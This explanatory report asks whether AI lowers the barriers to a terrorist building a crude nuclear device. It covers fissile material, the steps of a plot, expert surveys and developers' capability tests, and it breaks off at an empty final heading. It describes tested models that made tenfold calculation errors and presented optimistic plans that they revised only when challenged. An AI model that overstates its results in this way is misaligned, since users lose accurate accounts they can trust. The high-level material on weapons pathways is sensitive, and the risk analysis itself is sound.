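# Does AI remove the obstacles to a terrorist nuclear device?

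## What would a terrorist group have to do to build a nuclear device?

An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear explosive that a non-state group builds for itself. No group is publicly known to have succeeded, but some have tried. According to the US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study ordered by Congress, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly in the 1990s to mine uranium, hire nuclear scientists from Russia and buy Russian technology. Al-Qaeda reportedly looked for weapons and material on sale, courted insiders (people with authorised access to a nuclear site, its material or its information) and worked on its own design, with explosive tests in Afghanistan. The study describes the probability of nuclear terrorism as low and does not see an attack with a nuclear explosive as imminent, though it says more groups now have a motive. The subject still gets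 attention because even a poor device, set off in a large city, could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a newer worry has been that a group short of knowledge or planning ability might get some of it from an AI system. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report that technology leaders have given policymakers warnings of this sort for several years, and that some of the warnings may be overstated. Whether they are right about a nuclear device depends on what it takes to build one.

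### What the term leaves out

Three other things go by the name of nuclear terrorism, and they pose different problems for the people attempting them.

A group might steal a finished weapon from a state or be given one. Such a weapon would be reliable, compact and far more powerful than anything the group could make. But US weapons have use controls that block unauthorised detonation, and little is publicly known about the controls on other countries' weapons. The National Academies point out that thieves who could not defeat the controls might still remove the fissile material, but would then have to build an improvised device.

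A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual candidates include cobalt-60 and caesium-137, which hospitals and industry use widely and often guard less well. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find one buried in a Moscow park, and the authorities dug up a small explosive package containing caesium. The damage from a dirty bomb would be mostly economic and psychological. The committee considered it a likelier weapon than a nuclear explosive because the material is easier to get and the device is much simpler to build.

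A terrorist group could sabotage a nuclear plant without building a nuclear device. In August 2014, someone with inside access sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. No radiation escaped, but the costs were large, and investigators never identified the culprit.

From here on, this report examines only the improvised device. The boundary is not entirely clear, because much of the writing on AI and nuclear security treats theft of material and sabotage together. Both require someone to get past the protection of a nuclear site.

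### The first step: fissile material

A terrorist group would have to complete five steps: acquire the material, design the device, fabricate it, transport it, and deliver it to a target and set it off. Each step requires some mixture of information, physical access, equipment and practised skill. An AI model produces text, code, predictions and plans, so it can supply information directly, but it can help with access or equipment only by helping somebody obtain them. How far it can substitute for skill is disputed.

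Fissile material is material that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. When a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Few substances can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The two that matter for an improvised device are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

Uranium is a common metal, and a group could in principle mine it, as Aum Shinrikyo hoped to. But natural uranium is useless as a nuclear explosive because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about one per cent, so ordinary refining cannot separate them. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but each step separates the isotopes only very slightly and must be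 repeated many times, so enrichment plants are large, expensive and few. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent. By convention, uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it leaves the reactor in spent fuel, mixed with waste so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding. A chemical plant must then extract it to produce separated plutonium. This route therefore requires a reactor and a chemical plant, while the uranium route requires an enrichment plant. States have built all of these, but a terrorist group would almost certainly have to obtain material that a state had already made.

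The world has plenty of fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that at the start of 2025 there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that had not been through a reactor, and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium is in weapons or available for weapon programmes, and countries without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes. By contrast, about 430 tonnes of the plutonium is not available for weapons. Most of that is civilian stock, with the largest shares in Britain, France and Russia. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44 tonnes.

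The total is not about to shrink much either. India and Pakistan are still producing material for military purposes, and Israel is believed to be. Two efforts to dispose of surplus weapon plutonium ended in 2025, when the United States terminated its programme in May and Russia formally left its disposition agreement with Washington in October.

Much of this material lies outside international safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each state is responsible for physical security, such as guards and fences, so a store that no international inspector ever visits may still be very heavily defended.

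A separate set of rules for guards and fences sorts material into three categories by kind and amount. Category I, the top one, covers plutonium and highly enriched uranium above certain amounts, if the material has not been irradiated. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes it as the category that could lead most directly to an improvised device. Smaller amounts and less usable forms fall into Categories II and III.

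The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sets stricter rules for each higher category of material in storage during international transport. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reprints these rules in *Appendix E to Part 73*. Category III material must be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II material also needs constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I material, there are two further requirements: only people whose trustworthiness has been checked may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with forces that can come to their aid.

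The reference text for protecting material in ordinary use and storage is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). States decide how to carry out this guidance, so a building that holds "Category I" material may not meet the standard recommended for it. The IAEA is now revising the text for the first time in over a decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, argues in *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) that the 2011 version covers insiders too briefly, and that drones, cyberattacks and AI have changed the threat in ways its drafters hardly anticipated.

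All such protection follows two principles. The first is the grading just described, with the strictest measures for the most dangerous material. The second is defence in depth, which means independent layers of security, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. The layers have to detect an intruder and delay him until an armed response arrives. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adds that protection also relies on outsiders not knowing how a particular site is secured. An intruder therefore needs information as well as physical access, and this is one place where AI might make a difference.

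Acquisition mainly requires access, either the group's own or an insider's. According to the National Academies, states control almost all weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise, so a group would need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls, or its collapse.

### From material to a detonation

Design is the step that depends most on information. The group has to choose a design that will work with the material it has, and know enough physics and engineering to tell a sound plan from a bad one. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear explosive, given enough fissile material. The National Academies say that open sources on the subject are plentiful but of doubtful accuracy. Case Lackner and Kara write that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, while a crude device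 might not be. A crude device would have a low and unpredictable yield, and it might fail altogether or go off by accident.

Fabrication, which turns the design into an object, depends more on equipment and practised skill than the design stage does. The National Academies list what a group would need: a sanctuary, a technical facility, enough time, and trained people such as metallurgists, chemists, engineers and physicists. Some of what these people know is tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and working beside experts, and which written instructions do not fully convey. Mistakes also matter more at this stage, because a group can redraft a design but may be unable to replace a single stolen batch of material if a mistake ruins it.

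The group would have to arrange transport twice, first to move the material from where it was obtained and later to take the finished device to its target. If the owner has noticed the loss, states will be searching for the material while the group moves it. The committee calls detection and recapture the second line of defence, after denying access. Transport requires vehicles, documents and some knowledge of routes. It also requires access again, here meaning the ability to get through places where officials may be looking.

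Delivery means getting the device to the target and detonating it there. The group would need information about the target and access to it. Success would depend most on the earlier steps having gone right, because the group would probably have had no chance to test the complete device.

A group needs secrecy, money and people from beginning to end, and these needs conflict. Each extra specialist brings skill but may talk or be an informer. Buying equipment leaves records. Working more slowly allows more care in the workshop but gives the police longer to notice. The group can do some of the work out of order, such as settling on a design before it has any material, but it cannot skip a step. Its chance of overall success can therefore be no higher than its chance at the hardest step, which most specialists hold is getting the material.

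### Where AI comes in

"AI" covers tools that would help a group in different ways. The most familiar is the chatbot, a language model that answers questions. It can explain, summarise, translate and draft, but the user must still carry out the work. It is best suited to steps that require information.

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. It might search hundreds of documents, write and run a program, or correspond with a supplier. It differs from a chatbot in the labour it provides as much as in the knowledge, because it can do work that would otherwise require another group member, who would be a security risk. Bajema and Zarka, writing in September 2025, described agents mostly as the direction in which developers were heading. Agents have since become ordinary products, so judgements about AI from that time may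 understate their usefulness in particular. Agents are still limited to what can be done through software, so a person would have to take delivery of anything an agent ordered.

The third use is specialised software that predicts or optimises. Such a program learns from data about one narrow problem, such as how a material behaves or when a machine will fail, and may outperform any human at that problem while being unable to do anything else. Bajema and Zarka stress that it needs good data. Because the relevant data for nuclear weapons are scarce and often secret, they expect well-resourced states to gain most from custom systems, and non-state groups to rely on public chatbots and commercial software. The three uses increasingly overlap, and an agent can run specialised software on its user's behalf, which makes the software easier to operate but does not produce the missing data.

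Researchers use the word "uplift" for what a person can do with an AI system beyond what they could do with the internet, books and other people. Bajema and Zarka use it only for help to novices and call help to experts "raising the ceiling", but here it covers both. A chatbot that correctly explains how a chain reaction works shows some knowledge of physics but gives almost no uplift, because a person could find the same explanation in any library. A fair test therefore measures the difference between two efforts at the same task, one with AI and one without.

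How much AI helps a group depends on what it already has. A group with a trained physicist gains less from an AI's explanations of physics than a group without one, and a group with money can hire some of the help that a poorer one would seek from AI. It is also not always clear which technology provides the help. In the workshops behind Case Lackner and Kara's paper, which brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts, participants worried most about the ability of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to sift vast amounts of public information and draw conclusions from it. Some of the experts replied that rapid sifting was not new to the latest models. Still, if AI turns a year of reading into a week, a group that must stay hidden benefits from the time saved, even though it would have found the same facts eventually.

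Uplift on one step is also different from uplift on the whole undertaking. If a model made the design step trivial, a group with no fissile material and no way of getting any would be no more likely to cause a nuclear explosion. The model might still matter indirectly if the prospect of an easy design persuaded the group to look for material, a possibility the National Academies raise about technical information on the internet.

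## Why is getting the material considered the hardest step?

The usual argument rests on two claims. The first is that producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium is so difficult that only states have done it. The second is that making one crude bomb from material a state has already produced is also hard, but easier than many people suppose. If both are right, the chance of the whole effort succeeding is limited mainly by the difficulty of getting the material.

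In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Harvard researchers Bunn and Wier (2006) argue that the ingredients of a nuclear bomb are very hard to produce, but that once somebody has them, making a bomb is easier than many believe.

Bunn and Wier quote a 1998 US Defense Department estimate that 90 per cent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon lies in producing the material. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, spent more than 90 per cent of its budget on producing material. This is good evidence that a terrorist group could not make its own material, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to steal the material or build a bomb with it. A thief does not have to pay for an enrichment plant, so the cost of producing material is no guide to the difficulty of stealing it. And even a tenth of the Manhattan Project would be an enormous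 undertaking for a small group in hiding.

Bunn and Wier would reply that the group is attempting something much smaller. States want weapons that are safe, reliable and efficient, and that a missile or fighter aircraft can carry. A terrorist group needs only one device, which can be crude, unsafe and unreliable. They say sceptics conflate different tasks. One critic, for example, had pointed out that Iraq, with vast resources, struggled for years and never built a bomb. But Iraq spent its billions trying to produce the material, so its failure tells us little about a group that has stolen some. Bunn and Wier also think the security chief of Russia's atomic energy agency was wrong to say that terrorists could not possibly make a device even if they had the material.

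They write that a nuclear attack might be among the most difficult missions a terrorist group could try, and that nobody should exaggerate the danger. But they also argue that if a highly capable group did get enough material, there would be few grounds for confidence that it would fail.

States that hold the material have a strong reason not to give it away, because investigators might trace it back to them and the victim would then retaliate. Bunn and Wier therefore consider a deliberate gift unlikely and think a state is more likely to lose material through poor protection. When they wrote, the material was in hundreds of buildings in more than forty countries, under security that ranged "from excellent to appalling".

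Later work repeats the ranking. The National Academies, in *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter of the study that Congress ordered, found that getting enough fissile material remains the most significant barrier and that expertise is a lesser one. Case Lackner and Kara call access to material the "main bottleneck". This agreement is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because Case Lackner and Kara cite Bunn and Wier's article for the point, and the National Academies rely on the congressional assessment of 1977 for the feasibility of a crude design. Bunn and Wier do report that government studies have repeatedly reached the same conclusion. Still, the published case rests on physics, history and expert judgement, because no known group has ever had the material and attempted the remaining steps.

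Because getting the material is considered the hardest step, Case Lackner and Kara argue that AI developers can reduce the risk significantly without discussing the technical details of weapons. Developers can concentrate on whether a model helps somebody overcome the security around nuclear material.

### Two groups that tried

Bunn and Wier describe Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as the most capable and best financed of the groups that had pursued nuclear weapons up to 2006, so these two were the most likely to have been able to test the later steps.

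*New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024), another chapter of the same National Academies study, reports that Aum had money, but its uranium mining and its search for help in Russia both failed. The cult is remembered instead for its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Al-Qaeda seems to have got further in some respects. It had money and a sanctuary in Afghanistan. Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005) recounts an allegation that Osama bin Laden tried in the early 1990s to buy a canister of uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million and was apparently swindled. In August 2001 he met two Pakistani nuclear scientists. Later that year, crude sketches of nuclear weapons turned up in the group's Afghan training camps. Michael Scheuer, who had led the CIA's bin Laden unit, said that bin Laden asked a Saudi cleric whether his religion allowed him to use a nuclear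 weapon against America, and that the cleric approved.

The National Academies say nuclear terrorism requires access, capability and motive. Of these, al-Qaeda had plenty of motive, some of the capability and no access. Aum never had access either. Both efforts therefore stopped before the group had any weapons-usable material, as the standard argument predicts.

This is weaker support than it seems, because a group that fails to get the material doesn't show whether it could have completed the later steps. Bunn and Wier themselves call the available information sketchy, and say that none of it shows either group had put together the capabilities to make a bomb. Al-Qaeda might still have failed even if someone had given it the material in 2001.

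The alleged swindle in Sudan also suggests that the steps are hard to separate, because knowledge that belongs to the later steps can matter at the first one. It was both a failure to get material and a failure of expertise, since a buyer who understood uranium would have been harder to cheat.

### What the seizures show

Thieves have taken weapons-usable material before. Bunn and Wier report that by 2005 the IAEA had documented eighteen seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, all confirmed by the states concerned. A couple of years later, the non-proliferation scholar William Potter put the count at about twenty in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, his review of a book by Michael Levi. Both counts are now old, but they show that material can leave a state's control and that people have tried to move it.

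The seizures can't be used to estimate that chance, because each one is a theft that failed at a later stage, and nobody knows how many other thefts succeeded unnoticed. Bunn and Wier ask how many more there have been. Others compare nuclear smuggling to the drug trade, in which police intercept only a fraction of what moves, and conclude that the confirmed cases are a small part of the total.

There may be no large hidden trade in nuclear material behind the known seizures. Drug smugglers have steady customers and can write off a lost shipment, whereas someone who steals nuclear material may have a single small batch and no buyer. Police operations may also create some of the trade. Levi considers whether intelligence services might buy up material to drive terrorists out of the market, but notes that this could draw in more thieves and suppliers. A count of seizures could therefore rise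 because governments were looking harder, or because their undercover buyers had created the demand.

Better records at the source would help, but existing records had gaps too when Levi wrote. He contrasts the world's nuclear material with the gold at Fort Knox, whose custodians know exactly how much they have and hardly ever move it. There was no reliable world total for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and significant quantities were often on the move. Some countries had never carried out a physical inventory, so they could not be sure that none of their material was missing.

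So the seizures show that the first step is possible, but they give almost no indication of how likely it is. They also don't show whether a terrorist group was ever a buyer.

### Many obstacles instead of one

Levi (2007) takes the rival view, which considers the whole plot. *On Nuclear Terrorism* examines the obstacles, "large and small", that a terrorist leader would meet. Potter sums up its premise as being that the terrorists have to succeed at every stage, so the defence needs to stop them at only one. Levi calls this the "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", because what can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong. An imperfect layer of defence can therefore be worth having if there are several others.

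Levi uses cocaine smuggling to show how border control could deter a terrorist group. He cites US estimates for 2004 that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. A drug smuggler can accept those odds, but a group with one irreplaceable batch of material might not, especially as several analysts have found that many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, are cautious about their operations. Their members may be willing to die, but not without achieving something. Levi adds that only the richest groups could afford the material, and that police stings aimed at buyers would make any purchase riskier.

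The political scientist John Mueller is more sceptical in a chapter on nuclear alarmism for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He also thinks a group would have to overcome the obstacles one after another, but he finds several obstacles in getting the material, which other writers treat as a single step. Armed thieves would face guards and then immediate pursuit. He thinks corrupting insiders is more plausible, but the group would have to pay several brokers and other confederates, any of whom might betray it or supply something useless.

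Mueller also mocks past warnings. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, said that three or four men could destroy New York by smuggling in the parts of a bomb. In the 1970s the physicist Theodore Taylor thought it might already be too late to prevent a few home-made bombs. In 1995 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison warned of nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the decade unless governments acted. In 2004 he judged a nuclear attack on America within ten years more likely than not on the current path. Mueller thinks there have been no attacks because terrorists looked briefly at the possible routes to a bomb and saw that the effort would probably fail.

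In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison answers that officials, intelligence analysts and presidential candidates of both American parties almost all regard the danger as real. Their agreement shows that the fear is widespread but not that it is justified, and they may have picked it up from one another. Mueller's list of failed forecasts is better evidence, though it counts mainly against people who said an attack was likely. We cannot use it to tell whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

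The absence of attacks can't show whether terrorists face one great obstacle or many moderate ones. A single step with a one in a thousand chance of success would keep attacks very rare, but so would ten steps in a row with an even chance each, because a half multiplied by itself ten times is also about one in a thousand. The disagreement is about how a competent group would fare after it had the material. Bunn and Wier would not count on it failing. Levi sees a good deal more that could go wrong, though Potter places him in the middle of the range of expert opinion because Levi accepts that terrorists might build a device.

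In practice, the two camps recommend much the same first step. Levi calls state stockpiles the "gateways to nuclear terrorism", and his leading recommendation is to improve security for weapons and materials, which he thinks would also make the other defences more effective. An essay from the other camp, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, accepts that the world needs several layers of defence but argues that controlling the stockpiles offers the greatest leverage, because nuclear terrorism cannot happen if all the material stays under tight state control. No other layer can rule it out in this way. For example, a border force that stops nine smugglers in ten still lets one through.

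### An invented example

These numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of getting the material. If it does, it has a 60% chance of arriving at a workable design, then a 30% chance of fabricating the device, and then a 70% chance of transporting and delivering it. Multiplying the four gives a 0.126% chance that every step succeeds, or about one in 800.

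Now suppose that some outside help, from an AI system or anything else, improves one or more of the steps.

| Change | Chance of success | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00126 | 1 |
| Design becomes certain | 0.0021 | 1.7 |
| Fabrication becomes certain | 0.0042 | 3.3 |
| Transport and delivery become certain | 0.0018 | 1.4 |
| Everything except material becomes certain | 0.01 | 7.9 |
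| Chance of getting material rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.00252 | 2 |
| Chance of getting material rises from 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.01008 | 8 |

Even with perfect help on every other step, the difficulty of getting the material limits the group's chance of success to one in 100. But the group started at one in 800, so help that doesn't involve the material can still make it about eight times as likely to succeed. Material can therefore be the bottleneck even if AI help with design or fabrication could raise the risk a lot.

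The last two rows show why specialists still care most about the material. When the chance of getting it is very small, a modest rise in that chance can greatly increase the overall risk. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 adds more risk than making success at the design step certain. Raising it to 0.08 adds as much risk as making success certain at every other step, even though the group would still fail to get the material more than nine times in ten.

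If a group has a 0.01 chance of getting the material, its overall chance of success cannot exceed 0.01, however much help it gets with the later steps. How much that help could raise the risk depends on how hard the later steps are, which Bunn and Wier and the sceptics dispute. If the group has an even chance of completing them, perfect help doubles the risk, from 0.005 to 0.01. If there are many later obstacles, as the sceptics argue, and the group has one chance in a hundred of overcoming them all, perfect help multiplies the risk by a hundred, from 0.0001 to 0.01. The people who are least worried about nuclear terrorism today therefore have the most reason to watch for tools that make the later steps easier. People who already think those steps are manageable have less to fear from such tools, and should worry about how well the material is guarded.

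Getting the material may not always be the least likely step to succeed. If a state collapsed and the chance of getting material rose to 0.4, fabrication, at 0.3, would become the limiting step. Help with fabrication would then raise the maximum overall chance of success.

The example also assumes that one number can change without affecting the rest, but in a real plot the steps affect each other. If the help that makes the design certain also gives the group enough expertise to avoid a swindle like the one in Sudan, it might double the group's chance of getting real material. The overall chance would then be 0.0042, which is 3.3 times the original instead of 1.7, and the ceiling would rise from 0.01 to 0.02. Success at one step can also make another harder, as when guards notice a successful theft and start a search that hinders transport.

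Averages can hide another kind of dependence. Suppose only one group in ten is competent, and a competent group has a chance of 0.1 of getting material, 0.9 for design, 0.8 for fabrication and 0.9 for transport and delivery. The other nine have no chance of getting material, though some could manage a later step. The average chance of getting material is still 0.01, and the other groups' skills can be set so that the remaining averages also match the first example. But the average chance of success is about 0.0065, five times as high, because the only groups that can get material are also good at the later steps. Multiplying average odds across many steps, as a sceptic might, can therefore understate the risk. The risk also depends heavily on whether help reaches a group that is already strong or one that has no chance of getting material.

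The ceiling of 0.01 applies to one attempt. An NDU Press essay (2018) describes the investor Warren Buffett's reasoning that if the chance of a successful attack is 10 per cent every year for 50 years, an attack is almost certain. The same arithmetic applies to the much smaller probabilities in the example. One independent attempt a year at 0.00126 gives about a 6 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 years. If success at the design step were certain, this would rise to about 10 per cent. If the better odds also persuaded twice as many groups to try, it would reach about 19 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, since the police learn from each failure and the next group might too. Even so, a tool that improved no group's chance of getting material could raise the total risk just by leading more groups to try.

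### The ceiling without AI

Physics prevents terrorists from making the material, but preventing theft depends on guards, inventories, budgets and treaties, which governments can let decline. An assessment of what AI adds should therefore consider that the difficulty of getting the material may be changing for other reasons.

Much has improved over the long run. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and Russia ran joint programmes to secure nuclear material and give weapon scientists other work. One of them, Megatons to Megawatts, turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into ordinary reactor fuel. Bunn and Wier counted more than forty countries with the material in 2006, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's latest count is 22, although the two counts may not use the same threshold. Fewer countries with the material should mean fewer places where a group could steal it.

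The world's stock of highly enriched uranium has fallen, while its stock of separated plutonium has grown. Potter, using the International Panel on Fissile Materials' figures for 2007, put the totals at more than 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. The panel's figures for the start of 2025 are about 1,240 and 570 tonnes. The newer uranium figure excludes material that has been through a reactor, so the uranium comparison is rough, but the rise in plutonium is clear. A bigger stock makes any lapse in guarding more serious and a small loss harder to find in the accounts, though it does not automatically make theft easier, since one well-guarded store can hold many tonnes.

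Protection of nuclear material has begun to weaken. In *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, Scott Roecker, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on securing nuclear materials, says that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades. He reports that conditions in the countries with the greatest responsibility for material and facilities have deteriorated for the first time on the initiative's nuclear security index. He attributes this to more separated plutonium, a sharp fall in what countries tell one another about their security, and more violence and instability. Progress on protecting sites against insiders has stalled. World leaders discussed nuclear security at a series of summits between 2010 and 2016, but lower levels of government have handled it since. More than two dozen countries without nuclear power plants are now considering them, and some of the new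 reactor designs would use fuel that contains plutonium.

Roecker's organisation exists to press for better security, so it is likely to stress bad news. The index also combines several measures in one score, and a country can lose points for publishing less even if its physical security hasn't changed. But the lapse of American cooperation with Russia supports what he says about openness. The National Academies call the old joint programmes very effective and say that much has changed since, above all in relations between Washington and Moscow. Russia's departure from the plutonium agreement ended another form of cooperation. Outsiders now have less chance to see how Russia, one of the two largest holders, looks after its material. This does not show that Russia looks after it badly, and Mueller points out that the country has itself been a target of terrorism and has an intense interest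 in keeping control of its weapons.

The National Academies also worry about a sudden loss of control elsewhere, such as if Pakistan's economy collapsed or the Kim regime fell in North Korea. Mueller thinks that even then the weapons would probably stay under heavy guard, and that alarmed governments would hunt for any that went missing. But his argument is less reassuring about loose material, which would be harder to track than a complete weapon.

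Iran is now the most pressing case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked it again from February 2026, killing its supreme leader. The IAEA circulated its latest report on Iran to member states on 13 November 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the agency puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent considered weapons-grade. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month. They have been unable to do so since the bombing, and Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss their return while it was under threat of attack.

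Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany raised the matter at the agency's board. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Tehran has not said what happened to the stock, which "remains unaccounted for". The only inspections in the last quarter were at an undamaged power plant. The four governments complained that the agency had gone a year and a half without "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material was and how much there was.

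"Unaccounted for" means that inspectors do not know where the uranium is, not that anyone has stolen it. Neither news agency reports any sign that a terrorist group has some. Iran's officials may know exactly where it is, and most of the international concern is that Iran itself might use it for weapons. But the 440.9-kilogram figure dates from before the bombing. If inspectors return and find less, they will have to work out whether the missing uranium is under rubble, Iran has moved it, or someone else has it.

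## What do tests of AI models and surveys of experts show?

There is little direct evidence on how much AI changes a terrorist group's chances. Bajema and Zarka found few past cases of anyone combining AI with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so they asked experts what they expected. AI developers and the US government have tested AI models, but much of what they learned about nuclear weapons is secret.

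### Expert opinion in 2025

Over a year, Bajema and Zarka read the literature, interviewed specialists and sent out a survey of about 150 questions. They then held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry tried to forecast how AI might affect such weapons in the near term. They favoured experts who advise or support governments, because they thought much of the writing on the subject was speculative. Respondents saw only the parts of the survey that matched their expertise and interests, and most core nuclear questions received 20 to 42 answers. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies.

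The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up the work of people who already have expertise and resources but does much less for novices. They expected the greatest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation. Most thought that specialised predictive software could help with nuclear weapon design if it had good data, but that generative AI would be only a modest aid. Many interviewees said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers.

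This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if only a few groups could get fissile material, as in the earlier example of one competent group in ten, AI that speeds up the work would help those groups.

The survey had few respondents. Even in a random sample of 30 people, a 50–50 result could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction. These respondents were not a random sample, and experts who advise the same governments may share the same assumptions. Many of the nuclear findings concern states, such as the effect of AI on missile guidance or the upkeep of existing weapons, and have little bearing on a crude device built in hiding.

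The respondents were judging models that are now well over a year old. Some of their conclusions don't depend on the model, since a better chatbot doesn't make a guarded store easier to enter. But others do, such as Bajema and Zarka's decision to discount public chatbots partly because the chatbots invent facts, which a user without expertise may not notice. They also named developments that would expand AI's role: robots that can do hands-on work, and models that master the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology or advance science on their own.

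Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Neither task is much like working with metal in a secret workshop, but the experts who called generative AI a modest aid were probably not considering models this capable.

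Biological weapons offer a rough check on whether the survey is out of date. Most of the experts interviewed in 2025 thought AI did not fundamentally change the risk from less skilled groups trying to make them. A year later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was treating its models as able to give significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree who wanted to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says this is a precaution, as it is not certain the models have reached that level. Significant help may also fall well short of success, so the experts weren't necessarily wrong. But Anthropic, which had direct access to the models, was more worried about novices than the experts had been.

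The nuclear conclusion may hold up better, because material matters much more. But the part that rests on what a novice can learn from a chatbot deserves less weight now than in 2025. Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly, and that nuclear experts, whose field moves slowly, might become complacent about AI.

### What a test score measures

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. In the card for o1, a model from 2024, OpenAI described two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, from reactor physics to the theft of nuclear material. The second had 87 questions that required expert knowledge and extra calculation. On the first set, the finished o1 outperformed an older model, GPT-4o, by 20 per cent.

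OpenAI also had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear matters question a version of o1 that it had not trained to refuse. This matters because a model that declines to answer will do badly on a test whatever it knows. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government.

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model knows some of what a nuclear engineer knows. It doesn't compare a person who has the model with a person who has a library, so even a model with a perfect score might help no more than a library would. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than solving the open-ended problems a group would face. Because OpenAI's first set of questions covered reactors and dirty bombs as well as nuclear explosives, a model could improve its score without knowing anything more about an improvised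 device.

Above all, the score doesn't measure the chance of getting material. In the invented example above, that chance would stay at 1% even if a model made the design certain. Adding questions about theft doesn't solve this problem, because a model can describe past thefts correctly without knowing how a particular building is guarded. The score could also miss improvements that might help a thief, because a model could become much better at searching public records or writing persuasive messages without answering more nuclear questions correctly.

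Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical weapons come closer to measuring uplift. Experts worked through attack scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards, and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant that the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, so the scores measure what the model adds to those sources. A score of 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might give. According to Anthropic, the biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model's help would save an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0. With so few testers, the results depend a good deal on which experts took part.

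Some of these findings probably carry over to a nuclear plot. The testers found the model very strong at operational tradecraft and logistics and very reliable at reviewing literature, which fits the 2025 survey, where experts expected AI to help most with planning. But the model also made calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and presented optimistic plans that it revised only when challenged. People who knew what to challenge caught more of the errors. If nuclear work is similar, almost any group could use the help with planning, but only a group with some expertise could safely rely on the technical help.

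The biology results are also changing quickly. Graders estimated that teams using Claude Opus 5.5 would have needed 8.4 working days to reproduce their work without the model. For Mythos 5.2, released seven weeks later in November 2026, the estimate was 15 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the company's next threshold for biological weapons, but complains that nobody knows what number would have crossed it.

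Anthropic ran most of its tests itself, so outsiders rely largely on its own account of them. A centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared the system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with other cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the cards are and did not evaluate the models directly.

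### Where the nuclear results are

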